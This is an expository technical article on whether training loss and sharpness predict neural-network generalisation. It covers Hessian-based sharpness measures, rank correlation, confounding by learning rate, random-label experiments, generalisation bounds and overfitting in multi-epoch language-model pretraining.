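# Sharpness and training loss as predictors of generalisation, and when they say nothing about unseen data

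## Training loss, test loss and what it means for one to predict the other

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an output, such as a score for each of ten possible labels. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right, or nearly right, on a fixed set of examples with known answers. The goal is for the network to generalise, which means giving good answers on other examples.

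Researchers have long used training loss and sharpness, both measured on the training examples, to predict generalisation. Training loss measures how badly the network fits those examples, and sharpness measures how much that loss rises when the weights change slightly. Much of their appeal is that neither needs fresh data. The idea that low sharpness goes with good generalisation dates from the mid-1990s, and researchers still disagree about it, partly because the evidence conflicts and partly because they mean different things by "predict".

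### Losses, gaps and spare weights

CIFAR-10 is a standard benchmark of 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels and showing one of ten kinds of thing, such as cats, trucks or airplanes. Each setting of a network's weights gives one classifier for such images, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes learning as the search for a good setting.

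A loss function guides the search by giving each answer a penalty. For classifiers the usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The penalty is 0 for a probability of 1 and about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. The training loss is the average penalty over the training examples, and the population loss is the expected penalty on a fresh example from the same source. Because nobody knows the source exactly, people estimate the population loss with the test loss, which is the average penalty over examples held back from training. The generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss, as defined in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues,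 2019) uses error rates, the shares of wrong labels, instead of losses.

A small gap between training and test loss doesn't by itself make a model good. A network that guesses evenly among ten labels has a training and test loss of 2.3, so its gap is zero, but it is useless. Ranking models by gap gives the same order as ranking them by test loss only if they all have about the same training loss. Some studies try to predict the gap and others the test loss, so it is worth checking which one a study uses before comparing its numbers with another's.

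Training usually works by gradient descent. Each step computes the gradient, the direction in which the training loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. The learning rate, written η, sets the size of the move. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, which takes less computation but adds noise. Hyperparameters are the choices people make before training starts, such as the learning rate, batch size, number of layers and strength of weight decay. Weight decay is a penalty that keeps the weights small, usually through the sum of their squares.

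Modern networks tend to be overparameterised, meaning they have enough weights to fit the training set in many different ways. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) says that for most tasks they can fit it perfectly, so nearly all further improvement has to come from narrowing the gap between training and test loss. A setting of the weights that fits every training example exactly is called an interpolating solution. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) treats interpolation and overparameterisation as closely related, because the spare weights make an exact fit possible and also leave room to select the right one.

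It matters which solution training selects, because solutions that fit the training data exactly can perform very differently on unseen data. A memorising solution is an interpolating solution that fits each training example separately, as a lookup table would, and has learned nothing that applies to other examples. Its training loss is as low as that of a network that has found the real pattern. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reported something close to this in experiments where standard networks reached zero training error on images with random labels, while their test error stayed at chance.

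### A minimum in one dimension, and in many

Suppose a network has only one weight. Its training loss is then a curve, and gradient descent moves down the curve into a valley. Near the bottom, almost any smooth valley is close to a parabola, so moving the weight a distance d from the bottom raises the loss by about ½hd², where h is the second derivative, or curvature, at the bottom. Suppose two valleys have the same lowest loss, but h = 1 in one and h = 100 in the other. Moving the weight 0.1 from the bottom raises the loss by about 0.005 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The wide valley is called a flat minimum and the narrow one a sharp minimum, a difference that the training loss at the bottom does not measure.

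Real networks have thousands to billions of weights, and the curvature depends on the direction of the nudge. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights, describes the curvature in every direction. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of mutually perpendicular directions. They can be summarised in a single number by their sum, called the trace, or by the largest of them, called the top eigenvalue. The trace reflects the average rise in loss over random nudges. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022) explain in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* that the top eigenvalue measures the worst case, the rise in the steepest direction.

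The trace and the top eigenvalue can rank minima differently, even with only two weights. If one minimum has curvatures 100 and 1, and another has 60 and 60, the first is flatter by trace (101 against 120), but the second is flatter by top eigenvalue (60 against 100). Rescaling the weights can also change both numbers without changing the network's outputs, which is a separate problem for interpreting sharpness.

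The one-weight picture also shows why the learning rate has so much influence on sharpness. In a parabolic valley, the gradient at distance d from the bottom is hd, so one step of gradient descent takes the weight from d to (1 − ηh)d. If h is greater than 2/η, the factor in brackets is below −1, and each step overshoots the bottom and lands further away. Gradient descent therefore cannot settle in a valley with curvature above 2/η. This limit is 20 for a learning rate of 0.1 and 200 for 0.01. Real networks behave very similarly. When Kaur and colleagues trained an image classifier with large batches, the top eigenvalue at the end of training was approximately 2/η.

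### Four claims inside "X predicts generalisation"

Let X be any number computed from a trained network and its training data, such as the training loss or a measure of sharpness. At least four different claims go by the phrase "X predicts generalisation":

1. The bounding claim: the gap of a single model is at most some amount that depends on X.
2. The ranking claim: across a collection of models, lower X goes with lower test error.
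3. The one-sided claim: the models with the lowest X do well, though models with higher X may do well too.
4. The training claim: pushing X down during training improves test error.

A bounding claim normally rests on a theorem. Under stated assumptions, and with (say) 95% probability over the draw of the training set, the gap stays below a computable value. If models exceed that value more often than the theorem allows, one of its assumptions is false for them. A more common problem is that the bound is true but vacuous, such as a guarantee that the error rate is below 300%. According to Jiang and colleagues, almost all the bounds that existed in 2019 were vacuous on the deep learning tasks of the time. There have been few exceptions since.

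Even a tight bound can mislead about what drives the error. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, give the example of a linear classifier, which labels an input by the sign of a weighted sum. Multiplying all the weights by ten changes no label, but a valid bound on the error grows with the size of the weights, so it becomes ten times looser. In their account, the size of the weights is an effect of the data and the training method together.

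The ranking claim is statistical, so refuting it takes a rank correlation near or below zero over the collection in question, not just one pair of models in the wrong order. For sharpness, *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) calls this the strong hypothesis. It holds that sharpness correlates highly with generalisation, which would at least make a causal link possible.

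Their weak hypothesis is the one-sided claim that low sharpness is sufficient for good generalisation but not necessary. Sharp models that generalise well don't contradict it, although enough of them would refute the ranking claim. A model that is among the flattest but generalises badly would count against it. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) consider the strictest form of the claim, that all the flattest minimisers generalise well, and prove that it is false for some small networks.

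Testing the training claim requires two training runs that are alike except for a penalty on X. If the penalty lowers X and the test error doesn't improve, the claim is false for that setting. Jiang and colleagues give two reasons why a null result may not mean that X is irrelevant. The penalty may make the loss so hard to minimise that X never comes down, or ordinary gradient descent may already keep X low, so that the penalty has no further effect.

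Positive results also need careful interpretation. Cheng and colleagues distinguish explaining generalisation from regularisation, which steers training towards solutions that should generalise better. Weight decay, for example, penalises the sum of squared weights and often improves test performance. But that sum is a poor guide to which finished network generalises better, because in many architectures rescaling the weights can change it greatly without changing any output. A quantity can therefore be useful in training without ranking finished networks well. Helping generalisation is also different from causing it. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) studies grokking, in which test accuracy jumps long after the network has fitted its training set. Training for flatness made the jump happen significantly earlier but could not reliably produce it.

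### Ranking four models with Kendall's tau

Most studies of the ranking claim report Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two orderings of the same models. Take every pair of models. A pair counts as concordant if the model with the higher X also has the higher test error, and as discordant if it has the lower test error. Then

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (all pairs).

Tau is 1 if the two orderings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 on average if they are unrelated. Tau depends only on the order, so it doesn't matter whether X is ten times larger in one model than in another or only slightly larger.

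The table describes four invented models, two trained with a learning rate of 0.1 and two with 0.01. The larger learning rate gave flatter minima, consistent with the 2/η limit. The last two columns show test errors in two settings, one where large learning rates help generalisation and one where they hurt it.

| Model | Learning rate | Sharpness | Test error where large learning rates help | Test error where large learning rates hurt |
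|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 10 | 5% | 8% |
| B | 0.1 | 15 | 6% | 9% |
| C | 0.01 | 100 | 9% | 6% |
| D | 0.01 | 150 | 8% | 5% |

Four models make six pairs. Where large learning rates help, five pairs (AB, AC, AD, BC and BD) are concordant because the sharper model has the higher error. CD is discordant because D is sharper than C but has the lower error. So τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67, which looks like decent support for the view that flat minima generalise.

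Where large learning rates hurt, the sharpness values are the same, but only AB is concordant, so τ = (1 − 5)/6, or about −0.67, and sharper models tend to have lower test error. Within each learning rate, the order is the same in both settings. A and B are in the expected order and C and D are in the reverse order, so the average τ is zero. Sharpness therefore has no consistent relation to test error among these models once the learning rate is fixed. The learning rate is a confounder that affected both sharpness and test error, creating the correlation in one setting and reversing it in the other.

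Kaur and colleagues trained a VGG-11 network on CIFAR-10 to 99% training accuracy at a range of learning rates, using batches of either 100 or 5,000 images. Larger learning rates lowered the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, meaning flatter minima, at both batch sizes. Test accuracy improved with the small batches but levelled off with the large ones. Someone who had looked only at small batches would have seen flatness and accuracy rise together, and could easily have concluded that one caused the other.

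Andriushchenko and colleagues examined 72 versions of CLIP, an image model first trained on a much larger dataset. Other researchers had trained these versions further on the ImageNet photo collection with varying hyperparameters. The flatter models did consistently worse, not better, on altered kinds of image, such as sketches. Higher learning rates went with lower sharpness, as usual, but also with higher error on these images, apparently because big steps damage the features that CLIP had already learned.

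One remedy is to compare models that differ in only one hyperparameter. Jiang and colleagues compute tau within small groups of such models, average over the groups, and then average over the seven hyperparameters they varied. They motivate this with a made-up measure that tracks a network's depth perfectly and orders networks of equal depth at random. This measure gets a tau of 0.362 over their whole collection, but its controlled average is only 0.11. Results for individual hyperparameters can also differ in ways that a single average doesn't show. For example, one of their sharpness scores has a tau of 0.716 across learning rates and −0.359 across rates of dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

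The invented models A and C differ only in learning rate, but everything that the learning rate affects also changes between them. A high tau along that axis therefore doesn't show whether sharpness caused the difference in the gap or only changed alongside it. To address this, Jiang and colleagues also test whether a measure still carries information about the gap once the values of one or two hyperparameters are known. They call their whole approach only a small step towards establishing causes.

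### Two meanings of "no information"

The claim that X carries no information about unseen data also has two meanings, which people often confuse. It may mean that two solutions exist with equal X and opposite test results, or that the rank correlation between X and test error is near zero over a stated collection of models.

The two-solutions meaning concerns what is possible. If one network has learned the pattern, another has memorised, and both have the same training loss and sharpness, then no rule based only on those two numbers can separate them. Wen and colleagues construct such pairs, in which both networks have the lowest sharpness possible for an exact fit. Such a pair disproves the strict form of the one-sided claim. It may reveal little about the networks that training actually produces, since gradient descent might never reach the one that memorised. A collection of thousands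 of models could contain one such pair and still have a tau of 0.7.

A correlation near zero describes only the models it was computed on, and it can hide a relation between sharpness and test error. Tau detects only trends that consistently rise or fall. If four models have sharpness 1, 2, 3 and 4 and test errors of 9%, 5%, 6% and 8%, tau is exactly zero, although the models with intermediate sharpness have the lowest errors. Pooling models can also hide a relation that holds within subgroups. Among ResNet-18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and colleagues found a strong correlation within groups that shared the same data augmentation (random alterations of the training images). Across all groups, the correlation fell to 0.30 for one variant of the sharpness measure and −0.36 for another.

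In a small collection of models, tau can be high by chance. With four models whose errors are unrelated to their sharpness, tau will still be 0.67 or more one time in six. With 50 such models, tau varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so it is reasonable to read a value of 0.04 as no correlation.

### The answer depends on the collection

Asking whether sharpness correlates with generalisation is "ill-defined", in the words of Wen and colleagues, until someone specifies the collection of models. The same is true of training loss. Jiang and colleagues trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of three values of seven hyperparameters, and stopped each when its cross-entropy reached 0.01. They chose this stopping rule because, with a fixed number of passes through the data, training loss itself could have predicted the generalisation gap. Training loss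 has almost no chance to predict anything in their collection because it hardly varies, though the small differences left by imprecise stopping still gave it a tau of 0.149. In a collection that included half-trained networks, training loss would look like an excellent predictor. We could not infer much about either collection from the result on the other.

Studies of sharpness also differ in which models they compare. Andriushchenko and colleagues compare only models on the same loss surface, meaning the same architecture and the same training points, because, they argue, the geometric argument for flatness concerns one surface at a time. Jiang and colleagues mix networks of different depth and width, which is a harder test for a measure. Cheng and colleagues took pairs of models in which one had both lower sharpness and smaller weights, and counted how often that model still had the larger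 gap. With sharpness measured over fairly large nudges to the weights, this happened in 3% to 6% of such pairs within each of four network types on CIFAR-10, and in about 30% when they pooled models across architectures.

A measure can also change a lot with little change in test error. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained one network on pictures of clothing and tracked its path norm, a measure of size computed from products of weights along paths through the network. Cutting the learning rate of the Adam optimiser, a variant of gradient descent, from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm from around 0.1 to somewhere between 100,000 and a million, while the test error barely changed. The path norm would therefore look nearly worthless in a study that varied the learning rate finely, but this problem would not show up if the learning rate were kept fixed.

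Dziugaite and colleagues object to averaging results across settings, because they think a theory of generalisation should be judged by the setting where it does worst. They tested 24 candidate measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments to see how often each measure correctly predicted whether the generalisation gap would grow or shrink from one experiment to the other. Some measures did well on average, but none did better than chance in its worst setting.

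## When training loss says something about new data, and when it does not

A low training loss is good evidence of low loss on unseen data if there were only a few solutions that training could have produced. The simplest case uses error rates instead of cross-entropy, and starts with one classifier fixed before anyone looks at the data.

### Few classifiers, many examples

We can estimate that classifier's true error rate by counting its mistakes on N independent examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that this estimate is off by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²N).

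Training is different because it uses the examples to choose the classifier. Lin's lecture slides *Feasibility of Learning* give the example of 150 students who each flip a fair coin five times. The chance that at least one of them gets five heads is over 99%, though that student's coin is no different from the others. In the same way, a large collection of bad classifiers may well contain one that fits the training examples by luck.

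Suppose training chooses from a class of M classifiers. The chance that at least one of them is off by more than ε is at most the sum of the M separate chances, which is 2M·exp(−2ε²N). Setting this equal to δ, the risk of failure we are willing to accept, gives a bound that holds for whichever classifier training selects:

true error ≤ training error + √((ln 2M + ln 1/δ) / 2N)

A tighter bound holds when the training error is exactly zero. A classifier with true error above ε gets N independent examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is less than e^(−εN). Summing over M classifiers gives a true error of at most (ln M + ln 1/δ)/N, with probability at least 1 − δ. This result appears in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). The table shows both bounds for 1,000 examples and 95% confidence.

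| Classifiers in the class | Largest gap between training and true error | Largest true error if training error is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 points | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 7.3 points | 1.0% |
| 1 million | 9.4 points | 1.7% |
| 2^1000 | 59 points | 70% |

Going from one classifier to a million only about doubles the possible gap, because the gap depends on the number of classifiers, M, only through ln M. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes ln M as the result of considering M hypotheses instead of one.

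A class that can put two labels on 1,000 examples in every possible way needs at least 2^1000 classifiers. One of them will fit any set of labels, so a perfect fit guarantees at best an error rate below 70%, and random guessing gets 50%. More examples don't help while the class can still fit every labelling, because ln M then grows as fast as N. For real networks, counting classifiers gives a useless bound. A network with 1.65 million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has up to 2^(52.8 million) settings. With 50,000 training images, the second bound guarantees only an error rate below about 73,000%.

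### Networks that fit random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* showed in 2016 that real networks can fit arbitrary labels. An empty bound could not establish this, since the bound might only be crude. The researchers trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, then trained the same networks with the same hyperparameters on a copy with every label replaced by a random one. An Inception network with 1.65 million weights reached 100% training accuracy in both cases. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, about what guessing would give.

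Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor, and the networks could also fit images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has more than a million training images in 1,000 categories, an Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels without retuning. At least one network, the older image classifier AlexNet, failed to converge on random labels when trained with weight decay. The researchers also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 weights, a sixteenth as many as in the Inception network trained on that dataset.

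The experiment also provides a test for any proposed predictor of generalisation. A predictor that takes the same value after training on true and on random labels cannot distinguish learning from memorising. Zero training error fails this test. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) makes a related point, that we may learn nothing about generalisation from a proof that the optimiser converges.

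Many researchers took the result as a crisis for learning theory, because the usual bounds depended on how well a whole class could fit noise. Others now read it more calmly. Wilson (2025), for example, writes in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." Wilson relies on an old variant of the finite-class bound in which we give each classifier h its own prior weight P(h) before seeing the data. The weights add up to at most 1, and ln 1/P(h) replaces ln M in the bound.

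One sensible choice is to halve a classifier's prior weight for each extra bit in its compressed form. With 50,000 training images, a perfect fit and 95% confidence, the resulting bound puts the true error of a network that compresses to 8,000 bits (one kilobyte) below about 24%. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes will almost never compress below 166,000 bits, because the labels contain that much information. Its bound is above 100%, so the bound passes the random-label test. Wilson cites a bound of this type that puts the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights below 16.6%.

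Wilson also shows that simple models, such as a polynomial of degree 150 with stronger penalties on its higher terms, can fit pure noise and still do well on structured data. The 2016 team restated its original position in 2021, so researchers still dispute whether the older theory was adequate. That dispute doesn't affect the point about training loss, because in Wilson's account, too, a perfect fit is weak evidence of good performance on new data until we know how simple the network is.

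### Eight inputs and five labels

A small example from Lin shows why generalisation must depend on something besides fit to the training data. Suppose an input consists of three binary digits, so there are eight possible inputs, and each has one of two labels. The training set gives the labels of five inputs. The other three can be labelled in 2³ = 8 ways, so exactly eight functions fit the training set perfectly.

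Whatever a learner predicts for those three inputs, one of the eight labellings matches its predictions on all three, three match on two, three match on one, and one matches on none. That gives 3 + 6 + 3 + 0 = 12 correct answers out of 24, an average accuracy of one half. Every learner gets this average, even one that predicts the opposite of what seems sensible.

This is a "no free lunch" theorem. In the general version, from *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), every algorithm has an expected error of (k − 1)/k on unseen inputs with k possible labels. This is because, if all functions are equally likely, learning the labels of some inputs does not change how likely each label is for any other input.

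The premise that all completions are equally likely is a strong one. As the same paper points out, it implies that a sky that has been blue for the last thousand years is as likely to be green as blue tomorrow. The usual reply is that real tasks have structure and that training favours completions with the same kind of structure. Both claims are empirical, and there is decent evidence for each.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, including CIFAR-10. Labels drawn uniformly at random would almost never compress much, but these did, so the team could reject with extremely high confidence the hypothesis that they were drawn that way. They also found that language models favour simple number sequences even before training.

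In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) ran a larger version of the eight-input example, with 64 inputs for training and another 64 for testing. This leaves 2^64 functions that fit the training data perfectly, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than chance on the test inputs. They then trained networks to zero training error from two kinds of random starting weights, one of which made simple functions much more likely than the other. On simple targets, the networks with the stronger preference for simplicity made significantly fewer test errors. On very complex targets, both types did badly.

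A preference for simple functions must be strong to help, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. Even the worse networks started out giving the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability, but the growth in the number of functions outweighed this preference. A perfect fit is therefore informative about new data to the extent that the target is simple and the training method strongly prefers simple functions. If the labels are arbitrary, the counting argument applies in full.

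### Lower loss with the same answers

Training loss can also keep falling after the network's predicted labels have stopped changing. The margin on an example is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. With two labels and margin m, the cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which is about 0.127 at a margin of 2. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 5 multiplies every score by 5, which raises the margin to 10 and lowers the loss to about 0.000045. That loss is about 2,800 times smaller, but every training and test input still gets the same label as before.

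Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, explain that this also happens in ordinary training. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, cross-entropy can approach zero only if the outputs, and so the weights, grow without limit. The final size of the weights then depends mostly on when training stopped.

Scaling up a network's outputs can raise its test loss, because it makes the network more confident when it is wrong. If a network gets 95 of 100 test examples right with a margin of 2 and the other five wrong with a margin of −2, its test loss is about 0.23. Multiplying the outputs by 5 raises the loss to about 0.50, while the accuracy stays at 95%. If the network also gets every training example right, the same scaling lowers its training loss without changing any of its predictions.

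Test loss and other scores may reach their best values at different points in training. *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, reports an experiment in which one of the models was trained further for five passes through a dataset of instructions. Held-out loss was lowest after the first pass and rose after each later one. ROUGE1, which counts the words that an answer shares with a reference answer, peaked after the second pass. Growing overconfidence would produce this pattern, but the experiment alone doesn't show that it was the cause.

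### When each example appears only once

In one common situation, when the network trains on each example for the first time, training loss estimates test loss without bias, however many weights the network has. Stochastic gradient descent computes the loss on each batch before using that batch to change the weights, so the loss on new examples is as good as a small test. *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* (Aitchison, 2024) states that a batch's average loss is an unbiased estimate of the population loss if the batch is independent of the current weights, given the source of the data.

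During the first epoch, meaning the first pass through the training data, the loss on each batch estimates the loss on new data if it is measured before the model trains on that batch. This matters a lot in practice because developers of language models have usually had more text than they could train on even once. *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) made the equivalent point about gradients. With a stream of fresh examples, each step follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population loss.

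From the second epoch on, training loss is no longer a reliable estimate of loss on new data, because the weights already depend on the examples in the batch and a low loss may reflect memorisation. The same problem can arise in a single pass, since web text contains duplicates. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) used repeated documents for 10% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) and varied how often each document was repeated. For all model sizes, held-out loss was worst at an intermediate number of repeats. Even when a batch contains only unseen text, its loss only estimates the loss on more text from the same source.

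### When language-model data repeat

Repeating training text is becoming more important because compute is growing much faster than text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that pretraining compute grows by a factor of 4 each year and web text by a factor of 1.03. That paper and others study what happens when a model trains on the same text many times.

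A language model can train on the same data a few times without overfitting. In *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), held-out loss fell throughout training with four repetitions, but some models clearly overfitted with 128. In a 100-epoch run reported in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), held-out loss was lowest at epoch 16, then rose to well above its level after the first epoch.

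Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, found the same U shape in test loss while training loss kept falling. Kendall's tau between training and test loss would be close to 1 for models saved before test loss starts to rise, and close to −1 for models saved afterwards, when lower training loss goes with higher test loss.

Training repeatedly on the same data can greatly increase held-out loss. In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026), a model with 336 million weights was trained on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text, and its held-out loss rose from a minimum of 4.89 to 7.61 after 32 epochs of training. On average, the probability it gave to the correct next token fell by a factor of about 15.

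The turning point also depends on the amount of data, the size of the model and the recipe. Min (2026) varied all three in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*.

| Study | Distinct training tokens | Model size (weights) | Epochs at the lowest held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* | 7.4 million | 336 million | about 5 |
| Yang and colleagues | 10 to 100 million | one fixed size | 9 to 14 |
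| Kim and colleagues | 200 million | 150 million to 1.4 billion | 8 to 16, with tuned weight decay |
| Min | 1 billion | 1.5 billion | 8 to 32, depending on the recipe |
| Min | 1 billion | 153 million | 40 to 240, depending on the recipe |

Choosing a recipe by training loss can therefore pick the wrong one. Min trained the 1.5-billion-weight model with batches of 16, 64 and 512 sequences. Late in training, the runs with batches of 16 and 512 had lower training loss than the run with 64, but higher held-out loss. Min's likely explanation for the large batches is that their gradients are less noisy, and the noise had been limiting overfitting. With small batches, the model takes more steps per epoch, and eventually the extra steps only help it fit the training text.

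Much of the late rise in held-out loss is avoidable. Kim and colleagues found that a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million under standard settings. With weight decay of up to 30 times the usual strength, held-out loss fell steadily as the models grew. Yang and colleagues made the late rise smaller by averaging the outputs of several models trained independently on the same text. In their theory, derived for a much simpler type of model, the rise comes from errors that differ between models and so partly cancel in the average. Neither remedy makes training loss more informative, and finding the turning point still takes held-out data.

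### How fast the loss falls

The speed at which training loss falls may carry information about new data that its final value doesn't. The theoretical argument starts from the marginal likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the whole training set before it has trained on any of it. By the chain rule of probability, the logarithm of the marginal likelihood is the sum of each example's log-probability given the earlier ones. With the sign reversed, this sum is the total loss from predicting each example before learning from it. A model that learns quickly from a few examples gets a lower total.

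*A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) links training speed to model selection. For linear models, an estimate of the marginal likelihood is a sum of training losses recorded during training. A similar sum for neural networks trained with stochastic gradient descent predicted their final test accuracy. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) reports that the sum also predicted final test accuracy in architecture search, where the task is to choose among many network designs.

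The total loss over training can still be a poor guide to the loss at the end. Suppose that model A has losses of 1.0, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65 on four successive fresh batches, and model B has 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3. A has the lower total, 3.15 against 3.8, but B is much better by the end. In general, the expected excess loss after training is the difference between two successive totals, so the earlier losses cancel out (*Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Modern Machine-Learning*, 2025).

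*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) shows how the marginal likelihood can fail to predict generalisation. In its example, as the prior (the model's starting assumptions about its weights) becomes vaguer, the marginal likelihood (the probability of the training data under the prior) drops sharply. Yet two models with very different marginal likelihoods may generalise equally well, and a model with a higher marginal likelihood may even generalise worse. Training speed also predicts generalisation poorly in grokking, because test accuracy improves long after the model fits the training data.

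Newer work looks for other signals during training. *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2025) estimates the generalisation gap from gradients over the entire training run instead of from the final weights. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026) counts abrupt reorganisations inside image classifiers as they train. The count correlates with test accuracy, but less strongly on corrupted images than on ordinary ones.

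## How sharpness is measured, and what rescaling the weights does to it

Measuring sharpness involves more choices than measuring training loss. Researchers have to decide how far to nudge the weights, in which directions, and whether to report the average or the largest rise in the loss. They mostly use four measures, all of which have the same weakness. Rescaling the weights can change the measured sharpness a lot without changing the network's outputs at all.

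A network with two weights, a and b, is enough to show this. It multiplies its input by a, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by b. The middle step is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which is very common in real networks. Suppose the only training example has input 1 and correct answer 1, and the loss is the squared error. When a is positive, the loss is (ab − 1)², which is zero whenever ab = 1. The weight pairs (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1) therefore all fit the training set exactly.

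### Four measures and how they are related

Let L(w) be the training loss at weights w, and H the Hessian there. The radius, written ρ, sets the size of the nudges.

1. Trace sharpness is tr(H), the sum of the eigenvalues.
2. Top-eigenvalue sharpness is λmax(H), the largest eigenvalue.
3. Average-case sharpness is the mean of L(w + δ) − L(w) over random nudges δ, where each weight gets an independent nudge from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ρ.
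4. Worst-case sharpness is the largest value of L(w + δ) − L(w) over all nudges δ of length at most ρ.

The trace and the top eigenvalue describe the curvature at one point, while the other two measure the rise in loss over a region. A Taylor expansion links them. For a small nudge,

L(w + δ) − L(w) ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient. In the average case, the g·δ term cancels because δ and −δ are equally likely, and the other term averages to ½ρ²·tr(H). At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the worst nudge points in the steepest direction and raises the loss by about ½ρ²·λmax(H). For small radii at a minimum, then, average-case sharpness ranks models in the same order as the trace, and worst-case sharpness ranks them in the same order as the top eigenvalue.

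In the toy network, the second derivatives at an exact fit are 2b² for a, 2a² for b, and 2 for the mixed term. At (1, 1), every entry of the Hessian is 2, so its eigenvalues are 4 and 0. The eigenvalue 0 corresponds to the direction along the curve ab = 1, where the loss stays at zero. With ρ = 0.1, the Taylor formulas give a loss increase of 0.02 in both the average and the worst case. The exact increases are 0.0201 on average and 0.0214 in the worst case.

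The same ρ means different things in average-case and worst-case sharpness. In a network with d weights, a random nudge with standard deviation ρ per weight has a typical length of ρ√d. With 1.65 million weights, that is about 1,285 times ρ, the longest nudge allowed in worst-case sharpness, so we should not compare the two sharpness values directly.

Measured sharpness also depends on the set of training examples used. Andriushchenko and colleagues compute it on random batches of m examples and average the results, mostly using m = 256 for worst-case sharpness. Each batch gets its own worst nudge to the weights, so smaller batches tend to give larger values.

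### Estimating them in a large network

The Hessian of a real network is usually too big to store. With 1.65 million weights it has 2.7 trillion entries, or about 11 terabytes at 32 bits each. But the software that computes gradients can also multiply the Hessian by any vector without building the full matrix, in the time it takes to compute a few gradients.

Hutchinson's method uses these products to estimate the trace. It averages vᵀHv over many vectors v whose entries are randomly chosen to be +1 or −1. The diagonal entries of H add their full value to every vᵀHv, and the off-diagonal entries cancel on average. In the toy network at (1, 1), v = (1, 1) gives 8 and v = (1, −1) gives 0, so the average is 4, the correct trace.

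The simplest way to estimate the top eigenvalue is to multiply a vector by H repeatedly. If the curvatures are 100 and 1, the vector (1, 1) becomes (100, 1) and then (10,000, 1), which points almost exactly in the steep direction. The Lanczos method is a faster version that keeps the intermediate vectors and computes the best estimate it can from all of them. A variant, stochastic Lanczos quadrature, estimates the distribution of all the eigenvalues.

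Average-case sharpness can be estimated by nudging the weights at random and measuring the loss after each nudge. Worst-case sharpness requires a search for the nudge that raises the loss most. The usual method is gradient ascent, which takes steps that raise the loss and moves back to the edge of the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. Andriushchenko and colleagues use Auto-PGD, which was originally designed to find small changes to an image that fool a classifier, and found that 20 steps were typically enough. The search can miss the worst nudge, so its result is a lower bound on worst-case sharpness.

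### Why the radius matters

The Taylor formulas hold only for small radii, and which of two minima is sharper can change as ρ grows. For example, suppose the loss at distance d from one minimum is 2d², and at distance d from another it is ½d² + 100d⁴. Their curvatures are 4 and 1, so the second minimum is flatter by trace and by top eigenvalue. At distance 0.1 its loss is still lower, 0.015 against 0.020, but at distance 0.2 its loss is more than twice as high, 0.18 against 0.08. Studies that use different radii might therefore disagree about which minimum is sharper.

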